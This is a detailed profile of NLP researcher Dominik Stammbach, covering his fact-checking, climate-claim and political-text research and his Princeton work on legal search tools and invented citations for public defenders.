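# Dominik Stammbach: from fact-checking research at ETH Zurich to legal AI at Princeton

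## Education, supervisors and the move to Princeton

Dominik Stammbach is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. He wrote his doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, on automated fact-checking, which means using a computer to find evidence about a claim and classify it as supporting or refuting the claim. He then moved to Princeton University, where his main project has been AI for public defenders, the lawyers the state provides to criminal defendants who cannot afford their own. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2026) credits him and Peter Henderson, a Princeton computer scientist with a law degree, with engineering the office's new search tool for legal briefs. As of August 2026 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the position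 listed in Stammbach and Henderson's *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (2026).

### Zurich and Saarland

Stammbach began university in 2014. In an interview for Princeton CITP's *Meet the Researcher* series, he called NLP "sort of a random choice". He was good with computers and interested in the humanities, and NLP seemed to combine a bit of both. He became more interested later, as the models improved and he noticed that certain tasks had started to work very well. He also recalled a lecturer who called NLP scary because it mixes software engineering, advanced mathematics, optimisation, linguistics and statistics, and nobody can master all of them in detail. He advised students to settle for a high-level picture and carry on.

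Stammbach has a BA in computational linguistics from the University of Zurich and an MSc in language science and technology from Saarland University in Germany, according to his biography on Underline, a site that hosts recordings of conference talks.

Stammbach's first two papers, both published in 2019 with the computational linguist Günter Neumann, were about fact-checking, according to the publication list on NLPExplorer's *Dominik Stammbach* page. One dealt with answers in online question-and-answer forums. The other was an entry in the FEVER shared task, a competition in which research teams build systems to check claims against Wikipedia. His first papers with an ETH supervisor followed in 2020.

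### The doctorate at ETH Zurich

On his home page as a doctoral student, Stammbach named two supervisors, Elliott Ash and Mrinmaya Sachan. They come from quite different fields.

Ash is an economist and a lawyer by training, with a doctorate and a law degree from Columbia University, and holds a chair in law, economics and data science. "Most of my work uses text as data," Ash writes on RFBerlin's *About Elliott Ash* page. An economist who wants to study thousands of contracts or court rulings cannot read them all, so a program first converts each document into something countable, such as a topic, a category or a list of the obligations it contains. The economist then relates those counts to other facts. Bocconi University's *Elliott Ash* profile says that Ash prioritizes natural experiments, in which an outside event sorts people or places almost as a lottery would, because they can be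 used to identify causes rather than only correlations.

In an early joint project, published in 2020, Ash, Stammbach and three co-authors developed a method for extracting workers' rights and duties from collective bargaining agreements, the contracts between unions and employers. The method was "unsupervised", meaning nobody had to label example sentences by hand first. Ash and two of the same co-authors, Bentley MacLeod and Suresh Naidu, later returned to the subject in an economics paper on worker rights. Hand-labelling is a large part of the cost of such research, and Stammbach and Ash also tried to avoid it in two other papers, one on sorting documents into categories and one on finding the heroes and villains in a story.

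Sachan works in ETH's computer science department and leads its Language, Reasoning and Education Lab, which, according to a conference biography on All Academic, studies NLP and the use of machine learning in education, particularly automated tutoring. Sachan has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and also works on knowledge representation and reasoning, according to the Rycolab page at ETH. A second supervisor's contribution is hard to see from outside, but Stammbach and Sachan's two joint papers, both also with Ash, give some indication. Both are about method. One tests whether large language models can judge the output of topic models (programs that group documents by theme), and the other uses language models to help people label factual claims. Sachan therefore seems to have contributed more to the computer science, specifically evaluation and annotation, than to any one subject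 matter.

The computer science bibliography dblp, in its *Dominik Stammbach* entry, lists the thesis as *Towards Data-Centric Automated Fact Checking* and dates it 2024. A fact-checking system has a pipeline, which searches for evidence and then judges the claim, and a knowledge base, the collection of texts that the system treats as true. Most researchers took the knowledge base as given and tried to improve the pipeline. Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2021) took a data-centric approach in *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, keeping the pipeline fixed and changing the knowledge base. The dissertation's other main topic, according to Princeton CITP's *Dominik Stammbach* page, was how to extract the relevant evidence from long documents.

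### CITP and the POLARIS Lab

Stammbach had joined Princeton by 16 April 2025, when Princeton CITP (2025) published an interview with him. CITP is a research centre for digital technology and public policy, with people from many departments.

Within CITP he belongs to Henderson's POLARIS Lab (Princeton Language+Law, Artificial Intelligence, & Society), which works at the intersection of AI and law. Henderson has a law degree and a computer science doctorate, both from Stanford, and holds appointments in Princeton's computer science department and its school of public and international affairs. Princeton CITP's *Peter Henderson* page lists research interests ranging from AI safety and the reasoning of large models to legal doctrine.

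Henderson also regularly worked with public agencies before Stammbach arrived. In an article for CITP, Karen Rouse describes a project with the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, that found ways for the agency to use machine learning more fairly and efficiently. Henderson told Rouse that it was important to work directly with such organisations because their civil servants often want to improve things. The New Jersey project is a similar collaboration. It dates back at least to April 2024, when, according to Stammbach and Henderson, then-governor Phil Murphy announced a partnership between Princeton and the state's public defender's office.

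Stammbach has a leading role in the lab. In a November 2025 social media post, Henderson (2025) announced a new search service with CourtListener, a free online archive of American court opinions, and added that Stammbach "often spearheaded" the group's projects on access to justice. Stammbach has also written with lab members on the Princeton CITP blog about whether AI helps lawyers prepare for oral argument.

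Stammbach was already working on legal text before he moved to Princeton. He and Ash published on language models for legal text in 2020, and by 2023 they had papers on summarising court opinions and on how judges cite earlier cases. He also continued with his older subjects after the move. *Dominik Stammbach*, a bibliography on the CSAuthors site, includes papers from autumn 2025 on oil and gas advertising and on the political content of the texts used to train language models. The change at Princeton was that he now worked with a public office, which had its own documents and its own lawyers, who could try a tool and report what was wrong with it.

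### Collaborators

Most of Stammbach's papers belong to one of a few long-running collaborations.

| Line of work | Main collaborators | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated fact-checking | Günter Neumann; later Elliott Ash and Boya Zhang | 2019–2023 |
| Evaluation and labelling with language models | Mrinmaya Sachan and Elliott Ash | 2023–2024 |
| Climate claims and company reports | Markus Leippold, Julia Bingler, Nicolas Webersinke, Mathias Kraus | 2022–2024 |
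| Political text and narrative | Elliott Ash, with Maria Antoniak and later Philine Widmer | 2022–2024 |
| Court opinions and precedent | Robert Mahari, Alex Pentland and Elliott Ash | 2023–2024 |
| Public defence | Peter Henderson, Inyoung Cheong, Patty Liu | 2025–2026 |

Ash was Stammbach's most frequent co-author during the doctoral years. For 2020 to 2024, dblp lists 17 works besides the thesis, counting a preprint and its published version as one, and Ash is an author of 13. The other four are all climate papers with Leippold, whose group at the University of Zurich studies climate finance, specifically how companies report on climate matters and whether investors can believe them. Leippold's group was in effect Stammbach's second research group, and in 2024 he and Leippold were among the editors of the proceedings of a workshop on NLP and climate change.

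Mahari and Pentland, both from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought in American case law. Working with Ash and Stammbach, they wrote about the gap between NLP research and what lawyers need, and built LePaRD, a large dataset of passages that judges quote from earlier decisions.

At Princeton, Stammbach and Henderson wrote *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, with Cheong and Liu, its first two authors. Cheong had already drawn on legal experts to work out how language models should respond to people who want legal advice, in a 2024 paper listed on Cheong's home page. Princeton's *AI for Public Defense* page lists a team of one assistant professor, two postdocs and one doctoral student.

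### From a lawyer's question to a paragraph in an old brief

A public defender in New Jersey typed this question into the search tool: "Is consent to search valid if the motor vehicle stop was illegal?" In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) match it with a paragraph from an appellate brief, a written legal argument that a lawyer submits to a court reviewing a lower court's decision. The defence lawyer argues that the police held a driver for longer than the law allowed and then asked for consent to search without reasonable suspicion of a crime, and that the court must therefore exclude the evidence. The lawyer supports this with several precedents, which a colleague with a similar case can check and reuse.

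**Retrieval** is the task of finding that paragraph among tens of thousands of others. The older method, keyword search, scores each paragraph by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. This would partly work here, since "consent" and "search" occur in both texts. But the defender typed "illegal" where the brief has "unlawfully", and "stop" where the key sentence has "detention". A paragraph about consent to search a house might share just as many words but be useless.

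An **embedding** gets around this. It is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a model produces it in such a way that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The program computes an embedding for every paragraph in advance, computes one for the question when it arrives, and ranks the paragraphs by closeness. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

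Here q is the question's embedding, p is the paragraph's, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the bars mean length. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two, with invented numbers. The question is (0.8, 0.6), the paragraph on the overlong stop is (0.6, 0.8), and a paragraph on sentencing is (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. This is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the paragraph on the stop and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 for the one on sentencing, so the paragraph on the stop ranks higher, regardless of its exact wording.

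A model trained on general web text may give all paragraphs about police searches similar numbers, and so fail to separate them by what matters to a defender, such as whether the stop itself was lawful. **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task or kind of text. For text search, the examples are typically questions paired with the right paragraph and with some wrong ones. The training gradually adjusts the model's internal settings so that a question's numbers become more similar to those of the right paragraph and less similar to those of the wrong ones.

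To find out whether this helped, researchers need a **benchmark**, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. For a search tool, the answers are the paragraphs that people have marked as relevant to each question. A common score is Recall@5, the share of the relevant paragraphs that appear among the first five results. If three paragraphs are relevant to the question about consent and the tool returns two of them in its top five, it scores two thirds on that question. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. How informative that score is depends on the questions, since a model can do well on bar exam questions and badly on what a defender types in the middle of a case.

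All of this returns existing text, which the lawyer then reads. With **retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)**, the program also passes the retrieved paragraphs to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Instead of the paragraph itself, the defender would get a few sentences on consent and unlawful stops, perhaps with citations. That is quicker to read, but the model may leave out the detail that this driver's stop was unlawful because it went on too long, or it may cite a case that does not exist. Researchers call the second error a **hallucination**, output that sounds plausible but is false. Good retrieval makes such errors less likely, but they can still occur because the model writes the sentences.

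An automated fact-checker starts with the same kind of search, but its input is a claim instead of a defender's question, and it might search Wikipedia or a set of scientific abstracts instead of the office's briefs. It then has to decide whether the passages it found support the claim, contradict it or leave the matter open, a decision that a search tool can leave to the lawyer.

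## Doctoral-era research on fact-checking, climate claims and political text

### Checking a claim in three steps

The fact-checking programs Stammbach built label a claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. One example, from the study of knowledge bases by Stammbach and colleagues, is "Global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction". To check a claim like this, the program ranks every text in its knowledge base with BM25, a standard keyword formula, and keeps the top five. It splits these into sentences, and a classifier gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that it is evidence about the claim. A second classifier then uses the claim and the five highest-scoring sentences to choose the label. Both classifiers are fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers mostly used to classify text because it was not built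 to generate it.

When the program searched Wikipedia, it found a sentence about rising temperatures destroying habitats and endangering polar bears, another about bees, and a couple of bare article titles. It answered "not enough information", although a human reader might well have accepted the first sentence as support. When it searched scientific abstracts, it found a prediction that polar bears will largely disappear from the southern parts of their range by mid-century, and it correctly answered "supported".

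The classifiers were trained on FEVER, the dataset behind the competition that Stammbach entered in 2019. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Other annotators, who did not know the original sentence, then labelled each claim and marked the evidence for it. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built gave the right verdict on 50.91% of claims, but on only 31.87% when it also had to find the right evidence.

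Most of Stammbach's own FEVER work was on the middle step, choosing the sentences. Suppose the claim is that a film's director was born in Canada. One sentence names the director, and another, on a different page, gives the director's birthplace without mentioning the film. A program that compares each sentence only with the claim will probably miss the second one. In *Team DOMLIN*, Stammbach and Neumann (2019) therefore selected sentences in two rounds, using what they found in the first to guide the second. Their FEVER score, which also requires correct evidence, was 68.46% on the hidden test set. Stammbach was first author and wrote the paper at DFKI, a German AI research centre in Saarbrücken, before he went to ETH.

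Stammbach changed his method in *Evidence Selection as a Token-Level Prediction Task* (2021), which he wrote alone. He gave the model a whole document at once and had it mark all the evidence, so that it could process each sentence in context. This worked better than judging sentences one at a time on every measure of evidence selection he reported, and the full pipeline set a new record on FEVER.

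Stammbach wrote *e-FEVER* (2020) with Ash. They had GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, write short explanations of how the evidence bears on a claim, and released these as a dataset. Explanations are useful to readers who want to know why a program reached its verdict, but they are hard to grade. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which tests a later model on e-FEVER, points out that the usual score counts words shared with a reference text, and that a fuller explanation can score badly without being worse. Another dataset, *EX-FEVER* (2023), has explanations for more than 60,000 claims that require several pieces of evidence. GPT-3.5 was better at writing the explanations than at giving the verdicts, which is a reason not to take a convincing explanation as a sign that the verdict is right.

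### Where the evidence comes from

All of these systems searched Wikipedia, and the FEVER claims had come from Wikipedia in the first place. For the knowledge-base study, of which he was first author, Stammbach took the FEVER system that he and Ash had built in 2020, replaced its Wikipedia-specific document search with plain BM25, and ran it without further training on six sets of claims:

- 2,000 claims from FEVER
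- 300 claims from SciFact, about scientific findings
- 1,381 claims about climate change from Climate-FEVER
- 70 statements from the 2016 American presidential and vice-presidential debates
- 930 claims based on questions that people had typed into search engines
- 1,169 claims from Fool Me Twice, a game in which players write claims that are difficult to verify

The four sources of evidence were 5.5 million Wikipedia summaries, 77 million scientific abstracts, 2 million *New York Times* articles and Google search results. The figures are the percentage of claims that got the right verdict.

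| Evidence source | FEVER | SciFact | Climate | Debates | Search questions | Fool Me Twice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 74 | 39 | 43 | 1 | 38 | 24 | 37 |
| Scientific abstracts | 47 | 60 | 45 | 1 | 31 | 9 | 32 |
| *New York Times* | 55 | 39 | 43 | 10 | 36 | 16 | 33 |
| Google | 72 | 50 | 36 | 26 | 61 | 40 | 47 |
| No evidence | 38 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 21 |
| All four | 75 | 59 | 47 | 21 | 54 | 41 | 50 |

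Without evidence, the program almost always answers "not enough information", so that row is roughly the share of claims for which this is the right answer. On SciFact, searching Wikipedia added one percentage point over having no evidence, while searching scientific abstracts added 22. The program had not been trained on SciFact claims, yet with the right texts to search it did about as well as baseline systems that had. On the climate claims, the best single source added only 11 points. No source worked well on the debates, where the program identified barely any of the politicians' false statements.

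In most of its errors, the program answered "not enough information" when the claim was true or false. It rarely confused true with false. For a fact-checker, a wrong "not enough information" is better than a wrong verdict, and this pattern suggests that missing evidence was the main problem.

Searching all four sources together worked about as well as searching the best single source, and on two of the six sets it did clearly worse than searching Google alone. One SciFact claim was that a stem cell treatment causes more infections than a certain antibody therapy. When the program searched only the abstracts, it found the trial in question, which had reported fewer infections, and correctly refuted the claim. When it searched all four sources, web passages about similar drugs scored higher, and it answered "not enough information".

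Stammbach and colleagues then looked for a way to pick the source in advance, without labelled claims. The BM25 score was no help, since its correlation with accuracy was −0.05, but the sentence classifier's score had a correlation of 0.49. Choosing the source with the highest average score for each set of claims gave 51% accuracy overall, four points better than always using Google but only one point better than pooling all the sources. Choosing a source separately for each claim was worse, partly because the program became too confident in whatever it had found.

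The absolute numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because language models have changed the last step. In *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) had models write their own search queries, read the results, reach a verdict and cite their sources. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3, and the models did better with retrieved context. Ehrhart, Burel and Troncy still follow the older order of steps in *ClimateSense at ClimateCheck 2026*. They search 394,269 scientific abstracts with BM25, re-rank the results with five fine-tuned models, and then have a large language model give the verdict without training on the task. Such a system's results still depend on the collection it searches, so the 2021 finding about knowledge bases remains more relevant than the classifiers that produced it.

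### Environmental claims in company reports

A fact-checker also needs to know which sentences make a claim. AFaCTA (2024), Stammbach's paper with Sachan and Ash, deals with labelling factual claims. *Environmental Claim Detection* (2023), which Stammbach wrote as first author with Webersinke and three others, covers the same problem in what companies say about the environment.

They started from the European Commission's definition of an environmental claim, which is one that suggests or creates the impression that a product or service is good for the environment or less damaging than its competitors. They added claims about a company's own environmental performance. The claim had to be explicit in the sentence, and annotators could reject a sentence that was too technical for an average consumer. A sentence about farmers who must set aside 10% of their land for wildlife clearly counted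 as a claim. A company's general promise to work for "a sustainable world" was a borderline case, accepted on the grounds that sustainability includes the environment.

Sixteen people with training in sustainable finance labelled 3,000 sentences from company reports and earnings calls, with four people labelling each sentence. The researchers dropped the 353 sentences on which the vote was tied, because they wanted a majority behind any accusation that a writer had made a claim. This left 2,647 sentences, a quarter of them claims. The annotators were unanimous on 60% of the original 3,000, and overall agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Experts often disagree about what counts as a claim, which limits how well any model can do at this task.

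The usual measure for such a task is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are really claims) with recall (the share of claims that the model flags). On the test set, the largest RoBERTa model scored 84.9%. ClimateBERT, a smaller model with extra training on climate text, scored 83.8%, and DistilBERT, a small model without that training, scored 83.7%, so the extra training seems to have made little difference. Two older methods that rely on words and letter sequences scored 69.1% and 70.9%, missing many claims that contain no obvious environmental keyword. A model trained to find claims worth fact-checking in general scored only 33.9%, about the same as random guessing. The researchers used this result to argue for building a new dataset.

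They then ran ClimateBERT on 12 million sentences from managers' answers in earnings calls, where companies discuss their results with investors. The share of environmental claims doubled between 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, and 2019, by which time one company in ten made at least one such claim. The trend is probably more reliable than the absolute figures. The researchers had used a preliminary model to find likely claims for the dataset, so claims are much more common there than in ordinary company talk, and the test scores do not carry over directly to the calls.

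None of this establishes greenwashing, which the Commission describes as making vague, unclear or misleading environmental claims. One sentence in the dataset describes several initiatives an aluminium producer has started to cut its direct CO2 emissions. The model can recognise this as a claim, but nobody can tell from the sentence whether the initiatives exist or whether emissions fell. The annotation guidelines raised the related question of whether companies that make more claims also reduce their environmental footprint more. The paper does not answer that question or determine whether the claims are greenwashing.

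Progress on that second problem has been slow. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of the field, treats claim detection as one step among several. *EmeraldMind* (2025) identifies the lack of verified examples as a basic obstacle and attributes it to vague definitions, the expertise needed for labelling, and the legal consequences of calling a company's statement deceptive. The researchers knew of only one relevant public dataset and could use just 51 of its 91 claims, so they built a partly synthetic dataset of 620. Stammbach returned to the subject in 2025 with a benchmark on oil and gas advertising. The 2023 dataset had left out adverts, among other texts.

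The detection step has since become easier. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) puts the environmental-claims guidelines into a prompt, at several levels of detail, instead of training a model on the labelled sentences. Expert labels may still be useful, though. Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models* describes a comparison on a related task, sorting misleading climate claims into categories. A GPT model fine-tuned with expert feedback scored 0.84 out of 1, while GPT-4o without it scored 0.75, slightly below a small RoBERTa model at 0.77. Newer general models may have closed that gap.

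### A debate between models about climate claims

Leippold's group in Zurich developed Climinator, a system that combines two of Stammbach's research topics, fact-checking and climate. He is third of 13 authors on Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues (2025), *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models*.

Climinator runs several language models, called advocates, that draw on different sources, as its developers explain in the blog post *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*. One advocate is a general model of the GPT-4 type that answers from its training. The others use retrieval-augmented generation, each restricted to a set of authoritative texts such as the latest assessment reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, or reports of the World Meteorological Organization. Each advocate gives a verdict on the claim with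 its reasons. Another model, the mediator, collects these verdicts and reasons, prompts further discussion if the advocates disagree, and writes the final verdict. Keeping the sources separate until each has led to a verdict could avoid the problem in the stem cell example, where passages from a worse source displaced the right one.

To see whether the system would hold up against misleading arguments, the developers also added an advocate that argues like a climate sceptic, questioning for example how far the sea will rise or how much humans contribute to emissions. This is a sensible test, but it covers only the objections that a language model produces when asked to play a sceptic.

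On complex climate claims, the post reports higher precision and recall than off-the-shelf models but gives no numbers. When the developers tested detailed claims about regional temperatures, GPT-4o tended to give general statements or incomplete references, while the advocates with retrieval could cite specific passages. This advantage is expected, since GPT-4o had no reports to cite. A harder test would compare the advocates with a single model that had access to all the same reports, which would show how much the debate adds.

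The developers say the system's two main limits are that its collections need constant updating, because climate reports go out of date, and that it still needs other languages and regional data. The organisers of *ClimateCheck 2026*, a competition in checking climate claims against scientific papers, found that some kinds of climate disinformation are harder to verify than others. Insinuations about scientists' motives, for example, mostly cannot be looked up in any source, unlike false statements about temperature records.

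### Political viewpoints in language models

The two papers on political text study language models themselves. The first, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and three colleagues, 2024), examines whether a chatbot can accurately state a political party's position when a user requests it. ChatGPT did this badly for Swiss parties. Asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, it gave nearly the same "yes" for the centre-left, centrist, centre-right and right-wing parties, although their positions differ. When the researchers had it fill in a Swiss voter questionnaire, its answers came closest to those of the Green Liberal Party.

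The questionnaire was from smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates and that one in five Swiss voters consults before an election. Candidates can add comments to explain their answers, and the researchers had about 100,000 of these, on some 200 questions from three national elections. They used them to train Llama 3, in its small version with 8 billion parameters. Each training example had a prompt that named a party, a language and a question. With it came a real comment by a candidate of that party, and a comment on the same question, in the same language, by a candidate of another party. The training method, ORPO, minimises this quantity:

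loss = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

L_OR = −log σ( log( odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x) ) )

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to make the right party's comment more likely, and λ sets the weight of the second term, L_OR. Here x is the prompt, y_w the right party's comment and y_l the other party's. The odds of a comment are its probability under the model divided by one minus that probability, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both comments are equally likely under the model, L_OR is 0.69. If the odds of the right comment are three times as high, L_OR falls to 0.29. The model therefore has to learn what separates the parties, whereas fine-tuning alone would mostly teach it how Swiss politicians write.

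The trained model's answers for different parties shared about half as many words with one another as ChatGPT's did. To compare the answers with what candidates had really written, the researchers used MAUVE, a score on which higher means closer to the human text:

| Model | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 with ORPO | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, shown examples | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.38 |
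| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 | 0.08 |

The ORPO model's lead is much smaller against ChatGPT with a few examples in its prompt, which is the fairest comparison because a model trained on smartvote comments will naturally sound like them. Human judges preferred the ORPO model's answers in around 60% of comparisons, often because they were more accurate, but it won only 44% of the time when the judges based their decision on nuance. All of the commercial models in the comparison are now old, so the ranking is of little use for judging current chatbots.

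Stammbach and colleagues also proposed using a program to query the trained model for each party's view and have a stronger model summarise the answers, giving voters an overview instead of one opinion. They were cautious about using this approach, and called for more research and a public debate on whether AI should give people political information or voting advice at all.

The second paper, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), looks for the origin of such leanings in training data. Stammbach was the third of its four authors. The team sampled documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, about 5% of the documents from pre-training, the first and largest stage, had a political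 leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in pre-training. In the later stages, where only OLMo 3's data were available, a smaller share of the material was political but the imbalance was greater, at up to 6.3 to one. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers mistook left-leaning texts for neutral ones more often than they did right-leaning texts.

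The researchers then compared the stances in the data with those in the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. They counted the documents in the data for and against each policy. They then presented each model with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, for instance that childcare should be free for at least three days a week, repeating each statement 2,160 times in varied wording. The two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.88. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

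That is a high correlation, but it comes from only eight issues and does not establish cause and effect. The pre-training datasets correlate with each other at 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison which texts gave the model its opinions. Ceron and colleagues stress that the result is an association, and leave it to future work to test whether changing the training data changes the opinions. The Swiss experiment is slight evidence that it can, at least late in training, since 100,000 comments were enough to make Llama 3 argue for parties across the spectrum. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what the data contain, so that others can trace a model's opinions back to them. They do not ask developers to balance left and right in the data, because they doubt that real neutrality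 is possible.

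## What public defenders want from AI, and the case for search over generated text

Before he left ETH, Stammbach co-wrote *The Law and NLP* (Mahari, Ash and colleagues, 2023), which argued that lawyers had been slow to take up NLP partly because researchers were building programs that lawyers had little use for. The team read 171 papers that cited a 2020 overview of legal NLP and recorded what each was trying to do. The most common task, in 20% of the papers, was predicting a court's judgment. Only 10% were mainly interdisciplinary, and just one was a law review article.

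Programs that predict judgments usually take the facts of a case from the court's written opinion. But judges typically write their opinions with the outcome in mind, so their account of the facts already leans towards it. A lawyer with a new case has no such account. Mahari and colleagues wanted more research on tasks lawyers do all the time, such as finding the exact passage to cite from an earlier decision or checking that later courts have not overturned that decision.

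Their evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 2020 overview listed judgment prediction among its main tasks, so papers on that task were especially likely to cite it. A count of law review articles also measures legal scholars' interest rather than that of practising lawyers. For practitioners' views, the researchers drew on a survey of more than 50 senior attorneys from 17 countries who were attending a Harvard programme on leadership in law firms. Their needs may differ a lot from a public defender's.

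Among other things, the paper recommended that law firms use retrieval-augmented generation to draft new documents from their confidential files on past cases. At Princeton, Stammbach continued to work on search but mostly stopped using AI to draft text.

### Interviews with 17 people in public defence

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Cheong and colleagues held 14 interviews with 17 participants (earlier versions of the paper report 14 participants). Sixteen were current or former public defenders, six of them law professors, and one was an investigator in a defender's office. The researchers asked open questions and presented realistic cases. In one, police chase a driver with a broken tail light, search the car without a warrant because an officer reports a smell of marijuana, and find 50 grams of methamphetamine. The body camera's audio has gaps at crucial moments. Participants explained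 how they would approach such a case and which steps would take longest.

The team had expected legal research to be the main use for AI. Early participants made clear that it was only part of the job, so the researchers widened their questions and eventually divided the work into five areas.

| Area of work | Help that participants wanted | What they would keep for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence investigation | 16 wanted help making sense of evidence, 8 wanted to find key moments in recordings, and 5 wanted to remove duplicates or piece records together | Deciding what the evidence means |
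| Legal research and writing | 8 wanted overviews of large amounts of law, and 8 wanted a quick introduction to a new topic | Checking citations and most of the writing |
| Client communication and support | 4 used AI, or were open to using it, to reword messages or summarise documents | Conversations with clients, and social work |
| Courtroom representation | Some saw a use in preparation, such as summarising testimony | Speaking to judges and juries |
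| Defence strategy | A few would use it to compare options | Decisions, which also depend on the client |

Public defenders want help with evidence because there is so much of it. One participant described prosecutors handing over 12 hours of video, of which perhaps 10 had nothing to do with the crime. Another had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. A state defender said even plain transcripts would help, because "I read a lot faster than I can hear". Three participants had commercial tools for this kind of work in their offices.

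However, ten of the 17 participants (59%) had never used AI at work. One of the four barriers the researchers identified was cost, including the slow approval of public money for new technology. Another was office rules, as some offices allowed only the AI tools of Westlaw and Lexis, the two big commercial legal databases, and others had no formal policy. Confidentiality was every participant's main concern, and they would not put anything that identified a client into a system without their office's approval or a rigorous confidentiality check.

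Nine participants described a fourth barrier, poor output. A law professor gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounds reasonable and cites a case, but the case does not support it. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented case because the citation is real.

Confidentiality is a particular problem for evidence. Two participants from the federal system said that prosecutors sometimes share unredacted bank records, or warrants that identify informants, only if the defence agrees not to submit them to AI systems. These agreements rule out even transcription software, so defenders cannot use AI on some of the material they most want help with.

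The counts describe only this group, not American public defenders in general. The researchers wrote to more than 150 attorneys, and few replied. Princeton does not allow payments to government employees, so the team could offer its $50 only to people such as private court-appointed lawyers and law professors. Managers at defender offices often supported the study, but only one federal office arranged interviews. Professors were easier to recruit and made up about a third of the sample, although five of the six supervised students working in defender offices. The team also announced on its recruitment page that it was building a free AI tool for public defenders, which may have attracted people who already liked the idea.

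Participants mainly wanted help with evidence, and the partnership with New Jersey was already about a year old when the interviews began, so the interviews do not explain why the team built a search tool for briefs. They do support the choice in one respect, since participants said they usually draft motions from templates or from older motions that circulate in the office.

### The NotebookLM pilot

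New Jersey's public defender office also tried generated answers. Experienced defenders there put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's retrieval-augmented generation tool, and gave it a small set of relevant briefs to work from. Stammbach and colleagues report that 66% of the answers had problems, which they sort into three kinds:

- invented material, such as false citations, or wrong references to the briefs
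- failure to deal with the legal details of the question
- answers that were incomplete, too long or unrelated to the question

These problems range in seriousness from long-winded answers, which waste a few minutes, to invented cases, which can mislead a court and harm a client. The researchers give only one total, so we cannot tell how many of the 66 answers were dangerous. Some answers may also have been incomplete because the set of briefs was small.

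Stammbach and colleagues do not date the pilot or name the model version. The pilot probably took place between April 2024, when the governor announced the partnership, and January 2026, when the first version of the paper appeared. It did not test later models, which may do much better on the same queries. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender gives a broader reason for building its own tool. It says the commercial systems it tested with Princeton did not suit the language, legal reasoning or security requirements of public defence, but it gives no figures for those tests.

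### Invented citations in court

Stammbach co-wrote his lab's study of invented citations, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which the doctoral student Patty Liu led. The team combined its own searches with other public data and found more than 1,000 court filings with made-up citations. Many come from people without a lawyer. One tracker that Cheong and colleagues cite listed 1,345 incidents by April 2026, involving 803 people who represented themselves, 509 attorneys and 16 judges.

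Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer cases by giving the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two databases, and counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These are minimum rates, because the definition leaves out real cases that do not support the lawyer's point. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, so the results show uneven progress up to then but do not give a rate for current models.

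The researchers then tested whether AI could do the checking. They built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 of them from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. They planted errors in half of those 1,000, such as a nonexistent case, a wrong page number or a slightly altered quotation. The other 300 excerpts were statements by language models about what a court had decided, and only 42 of those were correct.

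The best system was GPT-5 set up as an agent that could choose its own searches and read the results before deciding. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. If both figures were averaged the same way, its precision was about 41%, so roughly three in five of its warnings were false alarms. In ordinary briefs, where errors are much rarer than in the benchmark, the share of false alarms would probably be higher.

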